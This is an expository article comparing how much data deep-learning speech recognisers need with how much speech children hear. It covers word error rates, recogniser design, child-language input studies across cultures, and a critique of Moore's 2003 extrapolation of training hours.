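# Deep learning for speech recognition, the data it needs, and how people learn speech

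## Speech recognition and what it means to need data

Speech recognition is the conversion of recorded speech into written words by machine. Dictation software, automatic captions and voice assistants all depend on it. Since about 2012 the most accurate recognisers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by running the network on examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting each number slightly to reduce it. This takes a lot of speech. The most competitive systems now train on tens of millions of hours, according to Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), while a human life of eighty years lasts about 700,000 hours, including sleep.

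Yet children learn to follow speech within a few years, and an adult who hears a new surname once often recognises it the next time. Cognitive scientists have therefore used speech recognition as an example of a machine reaching a human skill without learning the way humans do. How good the example is depends on what counts as data, which depends on how recognisers work.

### Sound in, words out

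A digital recording of speech is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. Recognisers usually condense the list into frames, one every ten milliseconds, and each frame holds the energy of the sound in about 80 frequency bands. An English word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds on average, or 25 frames, according to a standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The recogniser has to work out the written word from those frames.

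If a word always produced the same frames, a machine could look it up. A similar method worked in 1952, when Bell Labs built a device that compared each spoken digit with ten stored patterns, one per digit. It was right 97 to 99 percent of the time for a single speaker. But the frames for a word change from one speaker to another. They also change when the same speaker is in an echoing room, chats with a friend instead of reading aloud, or says different words before and after it.

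Running speech also has no reliable gaps between words. *Constraints on Theories of Human vs. Machine Recognition of Speech*, by the engineer Roger Moore and the psycholinguist Anne Cutler, gives the example of "phrase initial", which can briefly bring to a listener's mind *freight*, *fray*, *raise*, *niche* and *raisin*, which spans the boundary between the two words. Some words, such as "I" and "eye", sound exactly alike, so a listener can't distinguish them by sound alone.

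### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. One lines up the machine's output with a correct transcript, in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts the wrong words (substitutions), the extra words (insertions) and the missing words (deletions):

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "please call the doctor before noon" and the machine writes "please call a doctor be four noon". It has substituted "a" for "the" and "be" for "before", and inserted "four". Three errors over six spoken words give an error rate of 50 percent. The rate can pass 100 percent because insertions add errors without adding spoken words. Jurafsky and Martin give a real example from a telephone conversation in which a recogniser made ten errors over thirteen words, a rate of 76.9 percent.

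The measure is crude, and counts a missing "of" as heavily as a missing "Tuesday". Before scoring, testers also remove punctuation and "um" from both texts and decide whether "I'm" equals "I am". Different choices give different error rates. For Chinese, they count characters instead of words. The correct transcript may also contain mistakes, and on several test sets recognisers' error rates have fallen to the level of those mistakes, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) by Alibaba's Qwen team.

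A bigger mistake is to quote one error rate as if it described a whole system. On the public ranking that Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, the best average on short English recordings was 5.42 percent in March 2026. Such averages hide large differences between kinds of recording. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of one of the newest recognisers, gives error rates of 1.19 percent on clean English audiobooks, 15.27 percent on accented English, and 21.52 percent (of characters) on Mandarin meetings recorded with a distant microphone.

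Part of that spread comes from what people say and part from how they sound. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) can separate the two because in one of its test sets, of about 26,500 recordings, speakers of American English read the same prompted sentences into mobile devices. The most accurate of the nine recognisers tested had an error rate of 2.79 percent on White speakers and 8.45 percent on Black speakers reading the same prompts. An older network whose final training used 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks had an error rate of 1.79 percent on audiobooks and 32.15 percent on this set. Those 960 hours were enough for one kind of speech but not the other, so any figure for how much data speech recognition needs depends on the speech used to test it.

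### The parts of a recogniser

For decades engineers built recognisers from separate parts, and the parts are still the clearest way to see where the data go. The recogniser looks for the word sequence that is most probable given the sound. By Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability around, that is the sequence with the highest value of

P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left-hand factor is the chance that these words would produce this sound, and the right-hand factor is the chance that anybody would say these words. The left-hand factor is almost the same for "before noon" and "be four noon", so the choice between them depends on the right-hand factor.

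Three components supply the two factors. A sound model, or acoustic model, scores how well each stretch of frames fits each phoneme. Phonemes are the speech sounds that distinguish words, like the vowels in "bit" and "bat". In the classical design, the sound model was a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states. Each state can produce sound for a longer or shorter time, so the model can handle fast and slow speakers. A pronunciation dictionary, which experts write by hand, lists the phonemes of each word. A language model, which learns from text, supplies P(words).

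*No Need for a Lexicon?* (Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2017) reports how much training data Google used for a recogniser of spoken searches. The acoustic model learned from about 12,500 hours of speech transcribed by hand, and the language model learned from a billion words of text without audio.

Engineers first used deep networks to improve individual parts of this design, starting with the sound model and the language model. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) report in their survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* that these changes together cut word error rates by more than half compared with systems without deep learning. Engineers then asked whether one network could do the whole job, from frames to letters.

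A transcript doesn't show which audio frames each letter belongs to. The hidden Markov model had handled that alignment. An early solution for networks without one, connectionist temporal classification, has the network emit either a letter or a blank for each frame. Merging repeated letters and then dropping the blanks gives the text, so the ten frames "s – – e e – e e – –" become "see". Training raises the total probability of all the frame sequences that reduce to the right transcript, without anyone having to mark where each letter starts. Because the network chooses each frame's symbol independently of the others, it learns little about which spellings and phrases are likely. Later designs write the text one piece at a time, using both the audio and the text so far, so they also learn a language model from the transcripts.

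Sainath and colleagues tested the benefits and drawbacks of the merger. Their network that wrote letters directly had an error rate of 8.0 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the same kind of network writing phonemes, which a dictionary and a separate language model turned into words. The letter network correctly wrote "Easy Metallica songs" where the other produced "AZ Metallica songs". But the version with the dictionary did better on proper names and rare words, and spelled "Lindbergh" correctly where the letter network dropped the *h*.

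The newest recognisers bring back the separate language model in a much larger form. They feed the encoded sound into a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, like those that power chatbots. At least six of the ten most accurate systems in Srivastav and colleagues' English ranking do this. Much of what these systems have learned therefore comes from text rather than from transcribed speech.

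### The contrast with people

The best-known comparison of how much data people and machines need to learn is *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in *Science* in December 2015. They wrote that people can learn a new category from one or a few examples, while standard machine-learning methods need tens or hundreds. Their example was a person who sees one unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle and can then pick out others of its kind. They added that many leading approaches were also the "most data-hungry", and singled out the deep learning models that had set new records in object and speech recognition.

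The experiments behind this used handwriting. Each participant saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among twenty characters from the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent for a standard deep network for images and 8.0 percent for a deep network built specially for this task. The paper's own program, which represents a character as a sequence of pen strokes, chose wrongly 3.3 percent of the time. The paper mentions speech only briefly, as an example of success that required a lot of data and in a reference to a 2014 experiment by Lake and others on learning spoken Japanese words.

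That leaves a gap in the argument when it is applied to speech. The handwriting test counts examples of one new category, whereas the data a speech recogniser needs is normally counted in hours of recordings covering every word in the language. A person who can learn a new word from one example needed far more than that to learn the language.

### Four meanings of "data requirement"

The simplest way to measure speech data is in hours of audio. Unlabelled speech, which has no transcript, is cheap to collect, and recognisers can learn from it by self-supervised learning, in which the network learns to predict hidden stretches of a recording. Alibaba's engineers first train the sound-processing part of Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR this way, before giving it any transcripts. Hours of audio are also the measure closest to a child's situation. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial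 intelligence*, points out that infants pick up the sounds of their language and some of its words before they can talk, and so before their parents can give them much feedback. Dupoux concludes that a machine model of infant learning should take in raw, realistic recordings with few labels or none.

Supervised learning uses labelled speech, which pairs a recording with its written words, and infants get none of it. The number of labelled hours used to show how much speech people had transcribed, but it no longer does. The Qwen team pretrained the sound encoder of Qwen3-ASR on roughly 40 million hours of audio with machine-generated transcripts. The Hy ASR team had several recognisers transcribe each recording, combined the results by vote, and discarded the unreliable ones. Human transcribers contributed to these labels only indirectly, through the recognisers that produced them. A system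 may also need less data than it was trained on. The Hy ASR team got a better model from half of the original data after balancing it across domains and removing redundant recordings.

Recognisers can also learn from plain text, which Jurafsky and Martin note is far easier to find than text paired with speech. Google's 2017 language model was trained on a billion words, while the Qwen team trained the foundation of Qwen3-ASR on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words, and their equivalents in sound and images). Text probably helps most when the sound is poor. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30 percent of each recording, the audiobook network, which has no language model, had an error rate of 58.9 percent, against 33.9 percent for the larger Qwen3-ASR model. The two also differ in other ways, including the amount and variety of speech they learned from, so text cannot explain the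 whole gap. A two-year-old has read nothing, so whatever a recogniser gains from text has no direct counterpart in the child's hours of listening.

The 2015 paper uses the last meaning, which counts the examples needed to learn one new word, given everything learned before. By this count, recognisers need less data than their reputation suggests. Prabhavalkar and colleagues explain that a system with a separate model for each whole word would need unrealistic amounts of transcribed speech, since most words are rare. Recognisers therefore build words out of smaller shared units, and in the classical design a new word needed only a new dictionary entry and no recordings. Users of Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR can attach a list of unusual names to a request, and the system will favour them where the sound fits. This is a different problem from the one facing a person who hears a new name at a party, because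 the user supplies the spelling and the person has only the sound. For specialist terms, Alibaba's engineers also add training data, using one model to write sentences that contain the term and a speech synthesiser to read them out.

A comparison between people and machines is fair if it stays within one of these four counts, or if whoever makes it states the difference. Comparing 40 million machine-transcribed hours with the hours a toddler has spent listening mixes labelled with unlabelled speech and leaves out the text. Comparing those hours with an adult's single hearing of a new word is worse, because it leaves out the adult's years of earlier listening.

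Lake and colleagues partly dealt with this in their handwriting study. They gave the machines one example of each new character and varied how many alphabets they had learned beforehand. The standard deep network had an error rate of 13.5 percent after learning 30 alphabets, and 24.0 or 22.3 percent after learning only five, depending on which five. The error rate of their stroke-based program barely changed, at 4.3 and 4.0 percent with the two sets of five. The human participants had spent their lives looking at letters and shapes, but nobody measured that experience.

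## How much speech children hear, and what they learn from it

Researchers have tried to measure how much speech people have heard before they take a test. Their estimates for the first three years of life range from under two hundred hours to more than six thousand. Some of that spread reflects real differences between children, but much of it comes from how researchers recorded the speech and whether they counted speech that the child only overheard.

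### Recording a child's day

In the older method, a researcher visited the home, usually once a month, recorded for an hour, and transcribed the recording. Families may talk differently when they know someone is studying their speech, and an hour a month is a small sample of it.

Children can now wear a small recorder for a whole day. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, recorded children this way in a farming community in southern Mexico. They added a miniature camera that took a photograph every thirty seconds, to help work out who was talking to whom. The researchers stayed away during the nine to eleven hours of recording. They collected more than 500 hours of sound. Transcribing one minute took about 50 minutes, so transcribing everything would have taken some 25,000 hours. They planned for about ten hours of transcription and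 reported on ten children.

Annotators therefore work from short clips, and the rate of speech they measure depends heavily on which clips they choose. In the Tseltal recordings, the liveliest exchanges contained nearly four times as much speech to the child as clips chosen at random. A visit during such an exchange would give a rate far too high for the whole day. Random clips avoid that bias but leave little data per child. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) reports that hand annotations were too sparse to measure with confidence how much more children vocalise as they grow.

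Software can process every hour of a recording. The best-known system, LENA, combines a wearable recorder with a program that sorts the sound by broad type of speaker and estimates how many words the adults said. The estimate is rough, partly because speech lacks gaps between words. A newer program, ALICE, had an average error 17 percentage points lower than LENA's across four collections of English recordings, according to *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025).

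Both programs give wrong results when they misidentify the speaker. If a program counts some adult speech as the child's, the child's speech seems to increase more slowly with age than it really does, because the adults' speech changes less. Software also can't reliably tell whether an adult is talking to the child or to someone else in the room.

People also find it hard to tell whom speech is addressed to. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (2024) covers 69 day-long recordings from five language groups. Annotators marked the addressee of every remark in randomly chosen clips. When other annotators repeated a minute of each recording, agreement on the addressee ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 across the groups, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the second annotators did not speak the language they were judging.

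Estimates of how much speech children hear depend on what researchers count. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, analysed recordings of 24 children aged six months to nearly five years among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia. They estimated four times as much input when they included background sound, overlapping talk and vocalisations that weren't words as when they counted only near, clear speech.

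### From words per hour to hours by age three

Children hear about 600 to 3,000 words an hour, according to published rates cited in *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018), a mathematical study of how long a learner needs to acquire a full vocabulary. The rate depends on the family's social class and on whether the count includes overheard speech or only speech addressed to the child.

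Dupoux combined four studies to estimate that people speak to a child for between 700 and 4,000 hours by age four, or 8 to 44 million words, depending on the community. The hours and word counts are slightly inconsistent. At Dupoux's assumed 0.4 seconds per word, 8 million words take about 890 hours and 44 million take about 4,900. The hours match three years of Dupoux's yearly figures and the words match four, so it is safer to treat 700 to 4,000 hours as the total by age three.

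One case shows how such totals come about. In the 1980s the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley began recording American families for an hour a month. In Dupoux's reworking of their data, the 13 best-off families addressed about 2,150 words to the child per waking hour. With nine waking hours a day, the sum is

2,150 words × 9 hours × 1,095 days = 21.2 million words

21.2 million words × 0.4 seconds = about 2,350 hours

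That figure excludes speech the child overheard. Dupoux assumed that 64 percent of the speech in such homes was addressed to the child, which brings the total to 33 million words, or about 3,700 hours.

Small changes in the assumptions change these totals a lot. If the child is awake twelve hours a day instead of nine, they have heard about 3,150 hours of directed speech and 4,900 hours in all. If a word lasts 250 milliseconds, the average Jurafsky and Martin give for conversation, the original 2,350 hours fall to about 1,470. That is probably too short for speech to small children, since the average works out to 360 milliseconds a word in a Dutch study that timed the speech directly.

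The share of overheard speech is even less certain. The Dutch study followed only one child, who heard speech at a rate of 931 hours a year, 140 of them addressed to the child. Over three years, that would be 420 hours of speech addressed to the child, or about 2,800 hours including overheard speech. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million words by age three, or 3,300 to 4,400 hours at 0.4 seconds a word.

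### Communities where adults seldom talk to small children

The lowest figures come from the Tsimane, who live by farming, fishing and hunting. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) used observations that anthropologists had made for other purposes. The observers sat with a cluster of households for two or three hours and noted every half hour what each person was doing and whom they were talking to. Cristia and colleagues estimated from about 44,000 of these observations in six villages that people spent less than one minute per daylight hour talking to a child under four. Other people present at the same time and place received four times as much speech.

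At that rate, a Tsimane child would hear fewer than 170 hours of directed speech by age three. The method produces a low estimate, though, because observers could record at most two activities per person and counted any speech to a group as undirected. Casillas and colleagues cite day-long recordings of Tsimane children that put the rate as high as 4.8 minutes an hour, which would total nearly 800 hours by the same age.

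Recordings from other small communities give rates in between. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, a study of Shipibo-Konibo children in the Peruvian Amazon, found 3.9 minutes of directed speech an hour, almost half of it from other children. It compares this with 3.63 minutes for the Tseltal children and 3.13 for children on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. These are the rates for several groups, converted to hours by age three on the assumption of nine waking hours a day:

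| Children | Method | Minutes of speech to the child per waking hour | Hours by age three, speech to the child only | Hours by age three, with overheard speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 6 families | monthly visits | 22 | 3,700 | 6,100 |
| Hart and Risley's best-off group, 13 families | monthly visits | 14 | 2,400 | 3,700 |
| Hart and Risley's poorest group, 6 families | monthly visits | 4 | 700 | 1,100 |
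| Yucatec Maya, 6 families | monthly visits | 4 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Tseltal Maya, 10 children | day-long recordings | 3.6 | 600 | 4,100 |
| Rossel Island, 10 children | day-long recordings | 3.1 | 500 | 6,400 |

The visit-based rows come from Dupoux's yearly figures, and for Hart and Risley's families the share of overheard speech is assumed rather than measured. The day-long rows probably overstate overheard speech, because the cross-linguistic study found that children hear less talk between adults as they get older. Speech to the child stayed about the same over the first three years.

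A Chicago child hears about seven times as much directed speech as a Rossel child, but the Rossel child hears slightly more speech in total when overheard speech is included. Which count to use depends on whether children learn from conversations they are not part of. Cristia and colleagues, reviewing work in several societies, write that speech directed to children helps their vocabulary more than overheard speech does. The psychologist Laura Shneidman told Scientific American that in preliminary data, children in the United States remembered more from directed speech, while Mayan children remembered new information from both kinds.

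If directed speech has an advantage, it probably comes from the situation rather than from clearer sound, since somebody talking to a child tends to talk about whatever the child is attending to. Dupoux describes a test in which researchers ran a word-finding program on recordings of speech to infants and speech to adults. The program did no better on the speech to infants, and if anything slightly worse, because parents exaggerate some sounds but also vary them more. All of a recogniser's training speech is in effect overheard, so its hours are better compared with the total that includes overheard speech, even though the directed total is closer to what seems to help children most.

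The difference between rich and poor societies may also be smaller than the table suggests, because its highest figures come from visits. The cross-linguistic study, which used nearly the same method everywhere, found that children heard an average of 3.66 minutes of directed speech an hour, and the most talked-to child heard about ten. The Chicago estimate of 22 minutes is more than twice that maximum. After allowing for who was talking and how many people were present, the study found a higher rate in North America than on Rossel Island, but no detectable difference between North America and the Tseltal village. With only nine or ten children in each collection of recordings, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

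### The thirty-million-word gap

Hart and Risley's study became famous for its estimate that by age four a child in the most advantaged families had heard 45 million words and a child in the least advantaged 15 million (cited in *Socio-Economic Status and Language Development in Hearing Loss*). This 30-million-word gap has since shaped much of the research on children's language and social class.

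The 30-million-word gap is a large extrapolation from a small sample. The poorest group had six families, and the recordings ended at the third birthday, while the estimate runs to the fourth. The estimate also assumes that children are awake for about 14 hours a day. With Dupoux's figure of nine hours, the same recordings give about 28 million words against 8 million, which reduces the gap to 20 million.

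Critics also objected to what Hart and Risley had counted. In 2018 Douglas Sperry and colleagues argued that leaving out speech from other caregivers and talk around the child underestimates how much children hear, especially poorer children. This objection matters most for estimating the total speech a child hears, and less for explaining vocabulary growth if that depends on speech directed to the child.

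Later and larger collections support a modest difference. Two meta-analyses from 2022, one of adult talk in day-long recordings and the other of speech to children in everyday interaction, each found a small positive correlation between a family's social position and the amount of speech. Families with similar incomes also differ widely in how much they talk to their children. One of Dupoux's four sources is a set of day-long recordings from 29 low-income Spanish-speaking families in the United States, among whom the yearly total of speech directed to the child ranged from 32 to 650 hours. That twentyfold range is wider than the gap between Hart and Risley's richest and poorest groups.

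### What infants know by their first birthday

Under the assumptions above, a six-month-old has heard roughly 100 hours of directed speech in the Tseltal village and 400 in Hart and Risley's best-off homes. According to Dupoux, infants show the first signs of responding differently to the sounds of their own language at that age, and the fine-tuning continues well past the first year.

In a classic 1984 study, Janet Werker and Richard Tees tested infants on pairs of consonants that Hindi or Nthlakampx, a Salish language of British Columbia, distinguishes but English does not. The infants learned to turn their heads towards a toy when a repeating syllable changed. Most infants from English-speaking homes noticed the foreign contrasts at six to eight months, but few did by ten to twelve months. Part of learning a language is learning which differences to ignore, and the infants did this without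 anybody telling them which sounds counted as the same.

Infants begin to learn word meanings earlier than researchers once thought. In a study published in 2012, Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley showed infants of six to nine months two pictures, such as a food and a body part, while a parent named one of them. The infants tended to look at the named picture. This shows that they connected the sound with the right sort of thing, but not that they knew exactly which things the word covers.

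*Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports a similar test of common nouns with 21 Tseltal infants, aged about five to fifteen months. None could walk yet, and their mothers carried them on their backs for most of the day. The infants understood many of the words. At the village's usual rate, an infant of eleven months, the average age in the study, would have heard fewer than 200 hours of speech directed at it.

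In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether eight-month-olds could find word boundaries in continuous speech. For two minutes, the infants heard a synthesiser repeat four invented three-syllable words in random order, in a flat voice and without pauses. The only clue to the boundaries was that the next syllable was always the same within a word, but could be any of three at the end of a word. Afterwards the infants listened longer to strings that straddled a boundary than to the words themselves, which suggests that the words had become familiar.

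Two minutes is very little speech, but the task was also small, since every syllable sounded the same each time. In real speech nothing repeats exactly, as Räsänen (2026) stresses in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*. Räsänen also points out that a learner needs some words to find out which differences in sound matter, and needs the sounds to recognise the words, so it can't simply finish learning one before starting on the other.

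The simplification matters a lot for programs that use the same kind of statistics. Dupoux reports that some of them recover word boundaries well from error-free phoneme transcripts but fail completely on recordings. A program meant to discover phonemes in recorded speech instead found fragments of about 30 milliseconds, much shorter than a phoneme. The Saffran experiment shows that infants can use a statistical clue very quickly once they can tell the syllables apart, which its participants had spent eight months learning to do.

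### Large differences in input, small differences in milestones

Children who hear a tenth as much speech as others do not take many years longer to reach each stage, as they would if each stage required a fixed number of hours of speech. Dupoux gives the example of canonical babbling, when infants produce well-formed syllables such as "ba". It begins between six and ten months. If its onset varied as much as input does, some children would start at six months and others at five years. Casillas and colleagues cite a later study of British infants in which some did not start until fifteen months, which is a wider range than Dupoux's but still far from tenfold.

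They tested this directly with their own Tseltal recordings. They sorted the children's vocalisations into early babbling, canonical babbling, single words and combinations of words, and compared the ages at which each appeared with those known for Western children. They found no sign of delay, either there or on Rossel Island, where first words came around the first birthday and combinations a few months later. With ten children in each place and categories this broad, they could have detected a delay of a year but perhaps not one of two months.

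These stages are also where one would least expect the amount of speech children hear to matter, since babbling depends partly on the maturing of the mouth and the brain. Vocabulary is more sensitive to it. Casillas and colleagues cite several studies, mostly from Western countries, in which children who heard more directed speech built vocabularies faster and recognised familiar words more quickly. Among Yucatec Maya children, the variety of words in speech addressed to them at two years predicted their vocabulary almost a year later. In a 2023 study, the most diverse yet to use LENA, children who were around more adult talk also increased their own speech faster. In studies of this kind, the same program counts both the adults' speech and the child's, so the correlation can be distorted if the program confuses the two.

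Evidence for a lasting disadvantage comes from a task in which people hear a made-up word and repeat it, which uses some of the same skills as learning a new word from one hearing. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* reports that Tsimane children and adults scored lower than people of similar age and literacy in earlier studies elsewhere, even on made-up words of the same length. This fits the idea that hearing speech early in life improves a person's grasp of the sounds of words. The researchers are cautious about this interpretation because their study could differ from the earlier ones in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of what the participants heard as infants.

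## Moore's 2003 estimate: many lifetimes of speech

Roger Moore's 2003 paper *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* compared the hours of speech a person hears with the hours a recogniser would need to match a human listener. Moore estimated that the recogniser would need 600,000 to 10 million hours, or 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. The estimate predates deep networks, and the recognisers behind it had learned from 140 hours at most. Moore extended a trend line to roughly 10,000 times more data, and small choices about the line change the estimate a great deal.

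### How far behind people the machines were

For the size of the gap, Moore relied on a review by Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected the lowest published error rates for people and for machines on the same or similar recordings. Machines often made more than ten times as many errors:

| Speech | Machine errors (%) | Human errors (%) |
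|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings with any error) | 0.72 | 0.009 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5 | 1.6 |
| Queries to a naval database, 1,000-word vocabulary | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Newspaper sentences with loud car noise | 12.8 | about 1 |
| Business news read into a good microphone | 6.6 | about 0.4 |
| Business news read into a cheap microphone | about 24 | 0.8 |
| Telephone conversations | 43 | 4 |

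People also outperformed recognisers when context gave little help in guessing the next word. When engineers removed a recogniser's knowledge of which words tend to follow which, its error rate on the naval queries rose from 3.6 to 17 percent. Human listeners got only 2 percent of the words wrong in nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive".

The tenfold figure is rough because it depends on how the people are scored. Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition* (1996), asked 15 listeners to transcribe the business news. Their average error rate was 2.2 percent. Correcting their spelling lowered it to 1.6 percent, and also taking a majority vote among three listeners, which removes most slips of attention, lowered it to 0.4 percent. With the good microphone, the best machine made about three times as many errors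 as the average listener before spelling correction, and about twenty times as many as the three-listener vote after it.

The human error rate for telephone calls has the weakest support in the table. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced it to a "personal communication" with no further data. Two later measurements on similar calls gave 5.1 and 5.9 percent. The gap between machines and people has since narrowed. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a machine error rate of 5.14 percent on American religious radio, where two human transcribers differed from each other by 2.57 percent.

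### Errors against hours of training speech

Moore found few published figures on how errors fall as training speech increases. The most useful came from Lori Lamel's group at LIMSI, a French laboratory, which had trained a hidden Markov recogniser for broadcast news on different amounts of speech. *Portability Issues for Speech Recognition Technologies* (Lamel, Lefevre and colleagues, 2001) describes how the group trained a first sound model on one hour of carefully transcribed speech and used it to transcribe hundreds of hours of news programmes. They then trained new models on those machine transcripts, using all of them for the "unfiltered" version and only the stretches that agreed with the programmes' closed captions for the "filtered" version.

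| Hours of speech, unfiltered | 8 | 17 | 28 | 76 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, unfiltered (%) | 26.4 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 22.4 | 21.0 |
| Hours of speech, filtered | 6 | 13 | 21 | 57 | 108 |
| Word error rate, filtered (%) | 25.7 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 19.9 |

The drop from 8 to 17 hours is about as large as the drop from 76 to 140, so each doubling helps by a similar amount. Moore therefore plotted the error rate against the logarithm of the hours, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications, and the points fell close to a straight line. For the unfiltered version, the slope is

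26.4 − 21.0 = 5.4 points of error

log₁₀(140) − log₁₀(8) = 2.146 − 0.903 = 1.243 tenfold increases

5.4 / 1.243 = about 4.3 points per tenfold increase

and the line is

word error rate = 30.3 − 4.34 × log₁₀(hours)

At 10,000 hours the logarithm is 4, and the line gives an error rate of 12.9 percent. The error rate reaches zero when the logarithm is 30.3 / 4.34 = 6.98, which is about 9.6 million hours. Moore rounded this to 10 million and got 3 million from the filtered version.

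In a later lecture on the video site SuperLectures, Lamel pointed out that the error rate on curves of this kind starts to level off after 50 to 100 hours, so paying for more transcribed speech brings little return. This is compatible with Moore's straight line. If every tenfold increase in speech lowers the error rate by 4.3 points, the first 4.3-point drop after 10 hours takes 90 more hours, the next takes 900, and the next 9,000.

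### The hours a person hears

Moore pieced together an estimate of how much speech people hear. A Dutch study had found that babies hear about 20 minutes a day of speech directed at them, or some 120 hours in the first year. Hart and Risley's word counts for two- and three-year-olds, at 120 words a minute, came to about 800 hours a year. No published figures existed for adults, so Moore assumed that they sleep eight hours a day, spend a quarter of their waking time in conversation and listen for half of that, and hear another 3.7 hours of radio and television. This comes to about 2,000 hours a year.

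These assumptions give about 1,000 hours of speech heard by age two, 10,000 by ten, 100,000 by fifty and 150,000 by eighty. The first figure falls within the range of newer estimates. The later ones are guesses, but an error of a factor of two or three would matter less than the uncertainty about the machines.

Moore took ten as the age by which people recognise speech well, after hearing 10,000 hours of it. On the extended lines, a recogniser trained on that much speech would still get between 10 and 20 percent of words wrong. It would reach zero error at 600,000 to 10 million hours, which is 4 to 70 lifetimes of speech at 150,000 hours per lifetime, or 60 to 1,000 times what a ten-year-old has heard.

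An earlier version of the calculation, in Moore's *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), used only the first set of results. It estimated that up to 10 million hours of speech were needed, or 100 lifetimes at 100,000 hours each.

### How much depends on the line

The 600,000 at the low end comes from a second set of results by Lamel's group, which Moore added in 2003. It includes a recogniser trained on speech that people had transcribed by hand. Its error rate was 53.1 percent with 0.2 hours of speech, 33.3 percent with 1 hour, 20.7 percent with 33 hours, 19.1 percent with 67 and 18.0 percent with 123. The early gains are much steeper than the later ones, so these points don't lie on one straight line even on a logarithmic scale. Fitting a line by least squares to different subsets of them gives very different forecasts:

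| Points used | Points of error removed per tenfold increase | Error rate at 10,000 hours | Hours to zero error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 11.6 | below zero | 2,700 |
| Last four | 7.6 | 2.8% | 24,000 |
| Last three | 4.7 | 8.9% | 750,000 |

The first line predicts perfect recognition after about as much speech as a small child has heard, while the last predicts it after five lifetimes of speech. Moore's range for this data set, 600,000 to 800,000 hours, agrees only with the last line. Using that line is sensible because the most recent points are the best guide to what comes next. But the curve has already flattened once and may do so again, in which case even 750,000 hours would be too few.

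The points in the first data set lie closer to a straight line, but the forecast from them is not much more reliable. Lamel and colleagues also report a larger run that is not in Moore's table. With 238 unfiltered hours, the error rate was 20.2 percent, almost exactly on the fitted line. With 188 filtered hours, it was 19.4 percent, about 0.7 points above the line through the other filtered results. Adding that one result to the fit raises the forecast for filtered data from 2.8 million hours to 7.3 million.

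Zero errors is also the wrong endpoint for the extrapolation. The straight line continues below zero, giving an error rate of minus 4 percent at 100 million hours, and even people make some errors. In *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Thomas, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) had three professional transcribers work on broadcast news. The transcribers listened to each passage several times, and a fourth person checked the results. The best of the three had error rates of 3.6 percent on one test set and 2.8 percent on the other.

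If the target is 3 percent, the unfiltered line reaches it at about 2 million hours instead of 9.6 million. The line through the last three hand-transcribed points reaches it at about 175,000 hours, slightly more than one lifetime by Moore's count. In that forecast, the machine needs roughly as much speech as a person hears in a lifetime, instead of many times more, but still far more than a ten-year-old has heard.

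The hours of speech also leave out the text used in training. The language models behind most of these results had learned from more than a billion words, mainly from newspapers, news agencies and commercial transcripts of broadcasts. At the 14 million words a year that Moore assumed for an adult, hearing a billion words would take about 70 years, roughly a lifetime.

In one experiment from the second data set, Lamel's group cut the language model's text to 1.8 million words. With 135 hours of machine-transcribed speech, that recogniser had an error rate of 37.4 percent, about the same as the 37.3 percent that a recogniser with the full text reached after 4 hours. Removing most of the text raised the error rate about as much as removing 97 percent of the speech. So a forecast in hours of audio holds only for recognisers with the same amount of text.

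### Moore's conclusion

Moore used the estimate to argue that more data alone would not bring machines up to human performance, and did not expect anyone to collect millions of hours. Researchers instead needed methods that would let a recogniser learn more from each additional hour. The 2001 version went further, calling for "more structured models" and suggesting that the field might be wasting its data and missing the chance to find out how a person learns to listen in only a few years. Moore also noted that the comparison favours the machine, because a child has no transcripts and has to connect speech with everything else going on around them.

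The argument holds despite most of the problems with the arithmetic. A recogniser of that period would have needed far more speech than a ten-year-old has heard, whether the line reaches human performance at 175,000 hours or at 10 million. The only exceptions are the lines that include the very smallest amounts of training speech, and the later results had already departed from those lines.

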